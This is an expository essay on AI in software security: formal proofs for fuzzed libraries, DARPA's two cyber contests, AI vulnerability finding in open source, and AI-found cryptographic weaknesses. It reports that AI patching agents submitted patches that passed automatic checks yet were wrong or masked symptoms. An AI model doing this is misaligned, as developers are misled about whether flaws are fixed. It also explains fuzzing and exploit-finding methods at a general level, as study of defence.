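Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries. Google already tests these libraries by fuzzing, which means using small test programs for each library to feed it huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project turned 239 of these tests into theorems. Each theorem states that the test program finishes normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so fuzzing could never cover them all.

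According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, or 375 times the length of the original seL4 proof. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text. In 2017, Fisher and colleagues had advised against verifying existing code because people found it much harder than writing a program and its proof together.

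The theorems are much weaker than seL4's. They cover only what the test programs do, so a different program might call the same library in a way that no theorem covers. The test programs do one thing at a time, while many real programs do several at once. The proofs apply to machine code for RISC-V processors and a model of Linux, whereas most servers have x86 processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) has since presented a computer-checked proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux.

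Not crashing is also a modest requirement. A similar proof for OpenSSL could have ruled out Heartbleed if one of the tests had used the heartbeat function. It would not have ruled out the Bash bug, because Bash ran the attacker's commands without crashing. In one case Claude proved more than the absence of crashes. It proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format. This was possible because somebody had already written down what zlib should do.

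Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a verification company that sells help with those decisions, but the libraries support their point. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technology but does not feel confident in a system just because someone calls it verified.

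An autonomous vehicle contains plenty of code whose requirements are easy to state, such as the programs that decode images and read incoming messages. Attackers got into ordinary cars through code of this kind in a CD player and a Bluetooth connection, and proofs like Anthropic's could prevent many such attacks. Such proofs would not have prevented the attack on the Jeep, because its open service was designed to run any command it received.

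## Can AI defend software without human help?

In the 2015 agenda, Russell and colleagues gave intrusion detection, malware analysis and code analysis as examples of AI in cyber defence. Learned intrusion detectors have mostly been disappointing. The search for flaws in code has made much more progress, largely because a computer can check a reported flaw by running the program on the input that should trigger it.

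### Why learned detectors disappointed

The detectors in Terran Lane's thesis learn which commands a user normally types. Such a detector can be accurate and still nearly useless, because attacks are rare.

Suppose a company's network handles a million connections a day, and 20 of them belong to attacks. A detector catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless connections. Each day it raises about 20 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. The chance that a given alarm is real is

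(0.99 × 0.00002) / (0.99 × 0.00002 + 0.01 × 0.99998) ≈ 0.002

or about one in 500. If an analyst needs five minutes per alarm, the company needs more than 100 analysts working eight hours a day. Catching the last 1% of attacks would hardly change this. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless connection in 50,000. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, the year of Lane's thesis.

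In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning worked well for spam filters and product recommendations but was rarely used in working intrusion detection systems, which mostly relied on lists of known attack patterns. One reason was that errors matter more in intrusion detection. Recommending the wrong book does a shop little harm, but every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and every missed attack may be serious. They also argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at spotting something new. Normal network traffic varies so much that unusual activity is common and usually harmless, such as a new backup program that copies files at night. The detector reports only that something is unusual, and a person has to find out what it means. Sommer and Paxson still recommended using machine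 learning, but for much narrower tasks.

Malware analysis suits machine learning better. Konrad Rieck and colleagues, whom the agenda cites, ran malicious programs in an isolated environment, recorded each program's behaviour and grouped those that behaved alike. An analyst could then study one program from each group. The samples were already suspect, so the rarity of attacks was not a problem, and the task was to find similarities.

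Deciding whether an unknown file is malicious is harder, partly because its writer can change it to evade the detector. In 2019 the security firm Skylight added text from a popular video game to malicious files, and Cylance's commercial machine-learning detector then rated most of them harmless.

Ten thousand false alarms a day would not matter much if a program could separate them from real ones using few resources. Nobody has such a program for intrusions in general, but such programs exist for many software flaws.

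### Finding and fixing one flaw

The following C function handles a 64-byte message from the network. C counts from zero, so `msg[3]` is the fourth byte.

```c
void handle(unsigned char msg[64]) {
    char reply[16];
    unsigned int code = number(msg + 4);   /* bytes 4 to 7 */
    if (msg[0] == 'G')
        if (msg[1] == 'E')
            if (msg[2] == 'T')
                if (3 * code + 7 == 1000000)
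                    memcpy(reply, msg + 8, msg[3]);
}
```

The last line copies up to 255 bytes, as set by `msg[3]`, into a 16-byte buffer. As in Heartbleed, the program uses a length supplied by an untrusted sender without checking it.

One way to find the flaw is *fuzzing*, which here means sending the function huge numbers of varied messages. Testers usually add a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program at the first illegal memory access, because a small overflow may not crash the program by itself. A purely random message has a one in 16.8 million chance of starting with "GET", so a fuzzer sending 1,000 random messages a second would take almost five hours on average to produce one that does.

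Modern fuzzers do much better because they record which lines of the program each input reaches. If a message reaches a new line, the fuzzer saves it and changes it further. If it changes one random byte at a time, it needs about 16,000 tries for each of the letters "G", "E" and "T", or about 50 seconds in all. But only one of the 4.3 billion possible values of `code` passes the next check, and the fuzzer doesn't save near misses because they reach no new line. Trying every value would take about 50 days.

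*Symbolic execution* treats the bytes of the message as unknowns and collects the conditions for reaching a given line. To overflow `reply`, a message has to satisfy

msg[0] = "G", msg[1] = "E", msg[2] = "T", 3 × code + 7 = 1,000,000, msg[3] > 16

An equation solver immediately finds that `code` is 333,331 and `msg[3]` can be 17. But the number of routes through a program grows very quickly. With 40 independent yes-or-no choices in a row, there are about a trillion routes. Some conditions, such as those involving encryption, are also too hard for the solver. Engineers therefore combine the methods, using symbolic execution where the fuzzer gets stuck.

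It is much harder to prove that a patch is right than to prove that a flaw exists. An automatic patching tool could repair this function by inserting `if (msg[3] > 16) return;` before the copy, then rerun the message that caused the overflow to check that the error is gone. But `if (msg[3] == 17) return;` would pass the same test, although a stated length of 18 would still cause an overflow. A limit of 8 would stop every overflow but also reject legitimate messages of 9 to 16 bytes, and the tool would detect this only if it had a test with such a message.

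### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In 2013 DARPA announced a contest for cyber reasoning systems, programs that find, prove and repair software flaws without human help. The contestants' systems worked on DECREE, a simplified operating system that DARPA described as incompatible with any other software. A program on DECREE could make only seven kinds of request to the operating system, such as reading input, writing output and asking for memory, while Linux has hundreds. According to *cb multios*, a later adaptation of the contest's programs for ordinary computers, DECREE also had no threads, shared memory or standard C library. The contest's programs could still be complex. *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017) mentions text-based games, design software and web servers, which the systems had to analyse from machine code, without the source code.

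More than 100 teams registered for the Cyber Grand Challenge. In the qualifying round, their systems had 24 hours to work on 131 programs, each with at least one planted flaw. Seven teams reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. The final lasted 96 rounds and just over nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's record of the event, *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Each system ran its own copies of the same programs, and could patch them and attack the copies run by its six opponents.

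Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explained the scoring, which they had helped to design. A team's score for one program in one round was

availability × security × evaluation

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke the program or slowed it down. Without this factor, a team could have won with programs that did nothing, because such programs are perfectly secure. Security was 2 if nobody broke into the team's copy and 1 if somebody did. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of opponents whose copies the team broke into. A team that kept its own copy safe and working and broke into three of its six opponents' copies would score 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3.

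A team that replaced a program scored nothing for that program for one round, a penalty that reflected the expense of taking a real service offline. Over ten rounds, a team that made no attacks of its own would earn 18 points for a program if it patched immediately and successfully, whether or not opponents could break into the original. If it did nothing, it would earn 20 points if no opponent could break in and 10 if one broke in every round. Because competitors proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 programs in the final, Price and colleagues concluded that the best strategy would have been to wait for a successful attack and then patch.

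Mayhem, a system from the company ForAllSecure, won the contest and earned the company $2 million. TECHx's Xandra came second and Shellphish's Mechanical Phish third. According to *the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016), Mayhem won even though it did nothing for the last 30 or so rounds because it was receiving data too slowly. Shellphish later calculated that an entry that did nothing for the whole contest would have placed third. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) uses this result to warn against reducing security to a single number.

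The winning system, Mayhem, was still an advance. Its co-creator David Brumley wrote in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018) that fuzzing found 67% of the bugs it detected and symbolic execution found 33%. Often the symbolic executor reached a promising part of a program and passed the input to the fuzzer, which then found the flaw. Some of Mayhem's patches added general protection to a program whether or not it had a known flaw, and others added a check at the site of a particular bug. Mayhem then tested each patched program for errors and delays. If a patch slowed the program by more than 5%, Mayhem might keep running the flawed original.

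In an earlier study, Brumley's group ran Mayhem on 37,391 ordinary Linux programs. It produced 2.6 million crashes, which came from 13,875 distinct bugs, and 250 exploits that would give an attacker control of a command line. The cost averaged 28 cents per bug and $21 per exploit. Fewer than one in 50 of the bugs led to such an exploit, so the number of bugs is a poor measure of the danger.

Some other behaviour in the final had little to do with defence. One team inserted a decoy flaw into its patched programs. The flaw was easy to find but impossible to reach on the contest's hardware, and several opponents wasted attacks on it. Several teams put back doors in their patches in case an opponent copied the patches. Price and colleagues found no case of a team exploiting a flaw that another team's patch had introduced by accident.

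### Mayhem against people

The organisers of DEF CON, a hacker conference that began the same week, invited Mayhem to play in its annual contest against 14 human teams. In DARPA (2016), the agency's announcement of the winners, programme manager Mike Walker said it would be "shocking" if Mayhem finished anywhere but last. LegitBS (2016), the organisers of the contest, reported that Mayhem came last with 72,047 points, compared with 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winners, but that it had been ahead of human teams many times during the game.

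The comparison was not quite fair to either side. The human teams had to play in a format close to the Cyber Grand Challenge's, which suited Mayhem. But Mayhem had technical problems, and its developers recalled in ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast* that the programs were fewer and harder than in DARPA's contest. Mayhem's strengths were speed and precision. Once, the human team from Brumley's university suspected that a line of code was vulnerable but could not work out how to exploit it, while Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second. People were better at deciding where to look and at inventing new kinds of attack.

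DARPA reported that Walker called the 2016 final "clear proof of principle" that defence at machine speed was possible. That seems right for small programs on a purpose-built operating system, but the final left open whether the methods would work on software in everyday use.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest, run with the health research agency ARPA-H from 2023 to 2025, moved to real open-source software in C and Java, including the web transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The systems could read the source code and use language models. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the contest using its full database and the finalists' code. Some of them had competed, and others came from a company that worked with the organisers, so they had excellent access but were not independent.

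Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final. Their systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers scored 48 challenges drawn from 24 projects. Systems had to search a whole project in 16 challenges and examine a recent change in the other 32. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most newly written so that no language model could have seen them in training. They also supplied test programs for fuzzing, the kind that Anthropic and Theorem later turned into theorems.

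A working patch earned three to six points, and an input that proved a flaw earned one or two. Both lost value with time, down to half at the deadline. A system could earn up to seven more points by correctly linking a flaw to its patch or to a report about it, but a wrong link cost points because it would waste a developer's time. There was also a penalty for inaccuracy. According to Team Atlanta, whose system Atlantis won, the organisers multiplied scores by

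1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of correct submissions. With 90% correct, a team lost almost nothing. With 50% it lost 6%, and with 40% it lost 13%.

### Language models and fuzzers together

In six of the seven systems, language models helped the fuzzers by supplying starting inputs, usually by writing short Python scripts that produced them. Given the function above, a model could read the checks and write a script that produces a message starting with "GET" and containing 333,331, so the fuzzer would not have to guess these values.

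Five systems also used a language model to write an input that would trigger a particular suspected flaw. When an input failed, they could pass it to a fuzzer, since it might be close to one that worked. Suppose the model wrote a message with the right letters and code but a stated length of 16, which just fits. A fuzzer that changed one random byte at a time would trigger the overflow after about 70 tries.

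To find out how much the language models contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same projects under good laboratory conditions. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. In C it found 30 of 40, but in Java only 4 of 23, partly because the Java programs expected inputs with a more complicated structure. The contest systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzing missed, 15 of them in challenges that pointed to a recent change in the code. Language models also helped when an input had to follow a complicated file format or pass a check that random changes almost never satisfy. They did badly on long calculations, and no system produced an input that required several steps of encryption and encoding, each of which gave the model another chance to make a mistake.

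Team Atlanta built Atlantis from several systems, designed differently so that one failure would not stop the others. But a single line of its code stopped Atlantis from patching files with "fuzz" in their path, since these were normally test programs. A few hours before the deadline, the team noticed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names for an integration test. If the final had used the same names, Atlantis might have patched nothing. The team fixed the line, and later found that the names in the final would not have caused the problem.

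### How many flaws the systems found

In the final, the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 22 of 59 flaws, patched 15 and needed two hours on average.

DARPA has published two different percentages for the 54 planted flaws that the systems found. On the day of the awards in August 2025, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, gave the total number of planted flaws as 70, so the systems had found 77% and patched 61%. The organisers then recounted and arrived at 63. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) uses this total, which raises the shares to 86% and 68%. It also describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the systems had identified, but it is a share of all 63 planted flaws.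 The systems patched 43 of the 54 flaws they identified, which is 80%.

The cost of about $152 is the average for one successful task, not for one repaired flaw. A task could be a proof, a patch, a judgement on a report or a correct link. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. One good system would probably cost less, because several teams often paid to find and patch the same flaw.

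The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and 11 patches for them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, and the systems had patched 12 of those flaws.

### What decided the scores

Atlantis scored 392.8 points, Trail of Bits 219.4 and Theori 210.7. Zhang and colleagues attributed most of this gap to stability. Trail of Bits and Theori competed well early on, but their systems almost stopped scoring about halfway through. A likely cause is Wireshark, whose compiled test programs filled about a terabyte of disk space. Another system, Lacrosse, ran out of memory on its main computer and never recovered. BugBuster lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in how it submitted its work.

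Theori would have come second without the accuracy penalty. Its system sometimes wrote patches for flaws it had not proved, which can work when a flaw is easy to recognise but hard to trigger. Team Atlanta reports that three such patches were correct, but only 32% of Theori's patches overall were correct. The invalid ones came mainly in bursts on a few challenges.

Zhang and colleagues estimated that a system reliably running ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three. The scores are therefore poor evidence of which team had the best ideas, and better evidence of how hard it is to keep a complicated system running for six days without anyone to restart it.

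### Patches that pass the tests

Zhang and colleagues also tested two simpler patching tools, giving each an input that triggered the flaw. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but experts who reviewed them by hand found 20 to be wrong. MultiRetrieval, a small agent, produced 57 patches that passed, and the experts found 26 to be wrong.

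Many of these patches treated only the symptom. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for example, an agent might limit the loop to a fixed number of steps without correcting the logic that kept it going. Others blocked one route to a flaw but missed another, like the check for exactly 17 bytes in the example above. Some changed what the program did. In an image library, one patch stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, which no test covered. Another stopped a crash but introduced a memory leak.

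The best contest systems did better, probably because they tested each patch against several inputs, fuzzed the repaired program for a few minutes or had a language model review the change. Still, 16% of Atlantis's patches and 21% of those from Trail of Bits' Buttercup were wrong. None of the accepted patches from Shellphish's system were wrong, but it submitted relatively few. Every system failed to patch the same seven Java flaws, four of which were endless loops. An endless loop often leaves little evidence of where the fault is, unlike a crash, which usually gives a location.

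These error rates come from mid-2025 models, and newer models write much better code. But even with better models, a test suite rarely checks everything a program should do. A formal proof would be a stronger check, but it needs a specification of what the program should do.

### What the contests could measure

| | Cyber Grand Challenge final, 2016 | AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
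| Software | 82 programs written for the contest | 24 real C and Java projects |
| What the systems received | Machine code | Source code and test programs |
| Proof of a flaw | A controlled crash or a leaked secret | An input that caused a crash or other abnormal behaviour |
| Checks on a patch | Opponents' attacks and tests of function and speed | All teams' proofs and tests of function |
| Attackers | Six opposing systems | None |

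Systems proved a flaw in 24% of programs in 2016 and found 86% of planted flaws in 2025, but these figures measure different things. In 2016 a system had to write a working attack from machine code, and its opponents might already have patched their copies. In 2025 a system could read the source code and only had to trigger an error.

Planting flaws lets researchers calculate what share a system missed, which they cannot do for Firefox because nobody knows how many flaws remain. But planted flaws may differ from natural ones. Some in the 2025 final were back doors labelled with the word "flag", and a system only had to delete them. Real code had already survived years of testing, so its remaining flaws were probably harder to find.

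The rules also set what counted as a flaw and who would deal with the reports. In 2025 a system lost no accuracy points for proving the same flaw repeatedly, and Lacrosse submitted over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. A program that sent a volunteer developer that many duplicate reports would quickly become a nuisance. Neither contest tested whether developers would want the reports or accept the patches.

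### Finding flaws in widely used software

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Over the same period, AI-written reports about open-source software went from mostly worthless to high quality.

Mozilla's work on its Firefox web browser is the best example of large-scale repair. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025. On 21 April 2026 Mozilla released Firefox 150, which fixed 271 flaws that Anthropic's stronger Mythos model had found. The work took more than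 100 developers about two months, according to *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), an account by a developer of another project.

Anthropic had begun a wider programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. It gives companies and open-source developers access to Mythos to search important software for flaws, and Anthropic also reports some flaws to open-source projects itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, notes that by 22 May the company had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches. By October its models had produced over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000, and Anthropic named human review as the bottleneck.

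*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critique by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record on 2 November. Anthropic had marked 217 of them as fixed, 419 as withdrawn and about 1,650 as duplicates. Since early September, the record had grown by almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives 0.6%, but this understates how often developers repair the flaws, partly because many of the findings had probably not yet reached a developer. VulnCheck itself found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, more than twice the number of fixes in Anthropic's record. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German analysis that accepts part of VulnCheck's criticism, also objects that the record leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco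 find in their own products and fix privately. Still, even if the record lags, 15 new fixes in about two months is a small number beside 12,000 new findings.

### Whether a real bug is a vulnerability

Anthropic reports that 94.2% of reviewed findings are true positives. It says this figure includes real bugs that a project's maintainers, the people who look after its code, may not consider vulnerabilities. For example, a bug might be in code that an attacker can't normally reach. Outside security researchers confirm the findings before the maintainers judge them.

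The maintainers of curl judged reports from Anthropic's newer service, OSS Scanner, quite differently. According to VulnCheck, they had assessed 25 of 34 reports, accepting six as low-severity vulnerabilities and deciding that the other 19 were not vulnerabilities. These reports had not gone through human review, so they don't directly test the 94.2% figure. But a report can describe a real error that violates no security policy. A sanitizer can confirm an illegal memory access, but deciding whether it violates curl's policy requires knowing what curl promises its users, as the maintainers do.

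OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched on 8 October 2026, sends reports directly to projects that ask for them. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, it is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. GitHub and Microsoft, by contrast, ran a trial in which they first filtered thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, as Wolf and Cochran (2026) described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.

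AI has written patches for real projects too. In October 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its CodeMender system had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Researchers had reviewed each fix before submitting it. Claude also repaired bugs during Anthropic's work on formal proofs. These systems can do much of the repair work, but in most published cases a person still decides whether to accept a change.

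The developer who writes as pancake maintains radare2, a program analysis tool with over a million lines of code, as a hobby. He had spent years testing it with fuzzers and sanitizers, and earlier in 2026 he had fixed the bugs that OpenAI's Daybreak service found. When he signed radare2 up for OSS Scanner, he received 372 reports in one night, each with instructions for reproducing the error. He could find no false positives among them. The project's policy was to publish and fix every known vulnerability within 24 hours, and he was the only person available to do it.

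## Does progress in AI favour attackers or defenders?

AI that searches for flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Anyone with a comparable model could have found the same errors in radare2 and told nobody. In 2015, Russell and colleagues wrote that the conflict appears to favour defenders "from a cryptographic perspective". That was a reasonable view of encryption at the time, but AI has since found weaknesses in some encryption.

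### Why encryption favours the defender

Suppose an attacker wants a secret 128-bit key and can test 10¹⁸ keys a second. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible keys, so testing them all takes

3.4 × 10³⁸ / 10¹⁸ = 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds ≈ 10¹³ years

This is nearly 800 times the age of the universe, and each additional bit doubles it. AES, the most widely used cipher of this kind, repeats its scrambling step 10 times with a 128-bit key and 14 times with a 256-bit key. The longer key requires about 40% more computation from the user and multiplies the number of keys an attacker must search by 2¹²⁸. If AI gave attackers computers a million times faster, 20 more bits would cancel the gain.

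Intelligence doesn't help anyone guess a random key, but it might help them find a way to avoid guessing. This is a particular worry for public-key cryptography, which lets a browser and a website agree on a secret key even if they have never been in contact. In RSA, the oldest system still in wide use, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can factor the product can work out the private key. Mathematicians know ways to factor that are much faster than trying every possibility, so an RSA key needs about 3,072 bits to match the strength of a 128-bit AES key. Newer systems use elliptic curves, where 256 bits are supposed to be enough.

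For many public-key systems, cryptographers can prove that an efficient attack would also give an efficient solution to a particular mathematical problem. But how hard that problem is remains an open question, as Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*. AES has no proof linking it to such a problem, and people trust it because experts have attacked it for decades without much success.

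If a new attack reduces the work of breaking an *n*-bit key from 2ⁿ steps to 2ⁿᐟ², the designer can double the key length and be as safe as before. But if it reduces the work to *n*³ steps, doubling the key length only multiplies the attacker's work by eight, and the defender loses the advantage. A large quantum computer would make this second kind of attack possible against both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. NIST has therefore approved "post-quantum" replacements, mainly ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

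### What AI found in 2026

Until 2026, AI had mostly found errors in cryptographic software, such as a missing check, rather than in the underlying mathematics. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found better attacks on two algorithms, though the attacks did not affect systems in use.

One was HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model, working mostly alone for about 60 hours, then found a hidden symmetry that roughly halves its effective key strength. For the smallest test version, the work needed to recover a key fell from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026)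 reports that the recovery took three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and, Birch writes, withdrew the scheme. Longer keys could have restored its strength but would have made it larger and slower than its designers intended.

The attack on AES was more modest. It runs 200 to 800 times faster than the previous attack of its type, but it covers only seven of the ten rounds in the 128-bit version and requires the victim to encrypt an impractical number of messages chosen by the attacker.

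On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattices. One describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the other three support the security of lattice cryptography. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that a panel of cryptographers who saw the papers in advance judged that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, even against the lowest security levels. That is much slower than guessing the 256-bit secret that ML-KEM produces. The panel expected researchers to make the attack more efficient, but could not say whether it would ever threaten the standards.

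Two days later the NSA, the US agency for codebreaking and secure communications, and two other government offices jointly issued a more serious warning that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but on the same day the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, but they said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. NIST (2026) has also expressed confidence in those standards.

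Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) looked at the systems the NSA listed for replacement and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst was less sure, because the NSA had already preferred larger curves and long RSA keys in its earlier guidance. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was broken.

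Even if Schneier's source is right, "broken" could mean anything from a theoretical weakness to a practical attack. Breaking a 256-bit curve should take about 2¹²⁸ steps, and cryptographers would call it broken if somebody found an attack that took 2¹⁰⁰. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, that attack would still take about 40,000 years, while one that needed 2⁸⁰ steps would take two weeks.

These discoveries do not overturn the agenda's remark. Defenders have a replacement ready, and the best published attack that AI has found against it is far too slow to be practical. But the defender's advantage now also depends on how quickly they can change algorithms, which calculations based on key length leave out. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that American and British authorities had aimed to finish the change by the start of 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan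 to finish changing their own systems in the first half of 2027. Meeting either date will not protect messages that an adversary has already recorded, because a new algorithm protects only what people send after they adopt it. An adversary who recorded an email in 2026 can still read it after breaking the old algorithm in 2030.

### Why software has nothing like a longer key

Programmers have to find flaws one by one, while an attacker may need only one that they missed. They have no setting that doubles the attacker's work with each small increase in their own effort.

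Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Each has a 1% chance of remaining unfixed, and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each flaw that remains. The chance that the attacker finds at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

So a defender who removes 99% of the flaws still has a good chance of being broken into. Other assumptions give these results:

| Flaws at the start | Chance that a flaw stays unfixed | Chance that the attacker finds it | Chance of at least one usable flaw |
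|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 50% | 39% |
| 100 | 1% | 100% | 63% |
| 100 | 10% | 50% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 50% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 39% |

A program with ten times as many flaws is equally safe only if the repair process misses a tenth as large a share of them. To reduce the risk to one in a million in the first case, the defender would have to fix all but one in 50 million flaws. With encryption, adding 20 bits to the key reduces an attacker's chance of guessing it by a factor of about a million.

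The model is too pessimistic in one way, because it treats the attacker's chance of finding a flaw as independent of the defender's. A flaw that the defender's tools missed is probably hard to find, so the attacker will often miss it too. A single flaw may also not be enough. If an attacker has to get through three separate barriers, each with a 39% chance of a usable flaw, the chance that all three have one is only about 6%. seL4 isolates programs on this principle, with a much stronger barrier.

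### When both sides search harder

AI will probably make both attackers and defenders better at finding flaws. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when both sides in a conflict increase their investment, the growth often helps attackers at first and defenders later. If a few soldiers guard a long border, a small invading army can walk through a gap. Once there are enough soldiers to cover the whole border, adding the same number to each side no longer gives the invader gaps to walk through.

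The same pattern appears if attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker can use a flaw that they find and the defender misses, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *p*). With 100 flaws, the expected number of such flaws is

100 × *p*(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 1% this is about one flaw. It rises to 25 at 50%, then falls back to about one at 99% and 0.1 at 99.9%. Better tools hurt the defender until they find half of the flaws, and help from then on. But the defender is no safer at 99% than at 1%, and becomes much safer only when the tools find almost every flaw.

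If attackers and defenders use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps a defender who searches first. When people did most of the searching, their findings overlapped little. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits and estimated that outsiders would discover only about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. AI has probably raised that figure, since many people can now run the same model on the same code.

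*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), by Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson of Georgetown University, is less hopeful about the search for flaws. In its mathematical models, getting better at finding flaws could help attackers more than defenders, and automating the writing of exploits was worth more than automating the writing of patches. Installing patches faster could matter more than either. These results conflict with Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis less than they seem to, because a flaw that defenders have found still counts there as a gap in the defences until it is removed from users' computers.

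### Whether flaws run out

The long-term argument for defenders also requires the number of flaws to be limited. The security analyst Dan Geer asked in 2014 whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing 50 flaws makes a program much safer if it has 100, but changes almost nothing if it has a million, because attackers will find others.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) examined vulnerabilities reported in the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years. Of these, 62% were already in the code when the study began, and the rate at which people reported these older flaws fell over time. This suggests that the supply of vulnerabilities in unchanged code does shrink. But OpenBSD's developers care unusually strongly about security, and a falling rate can also mean that people are looking less hard.

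Most code keeps changing, and changes add new flaws. If developers add 50 flaws a year and find a quarter of the existing flaws each year, the number of flaws settles at 50 / 0.25 = 200. If AI helps them find 90% a year, it settles at about 56. The flaws never run out, but those that remain are newer. Developers can do better still by running the same search before they release the code, so that they can fix flaws before attackers can exploit them.

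Mozilla's hundreds of fixes to Firefox are consistent with this account but don't prove it. The answer now depends on whether stronger models keep finding old flaws at the same rate or mostly find flaws in new code.

### From the patch to the user

After someone reports a flaw, the developer has to confirm it, then write, test and release a patch. Users then have to install the patch, often after testing it themselves. Attackers can also use the patch to locate the flaw, by comparing the old version of the program with the new one. In 2008 David Brumley, later a co-creator of Mayhem, and colleagues built a tool that did this for five Microsoft programs and produced working attacks within minutes of receiving the patch.

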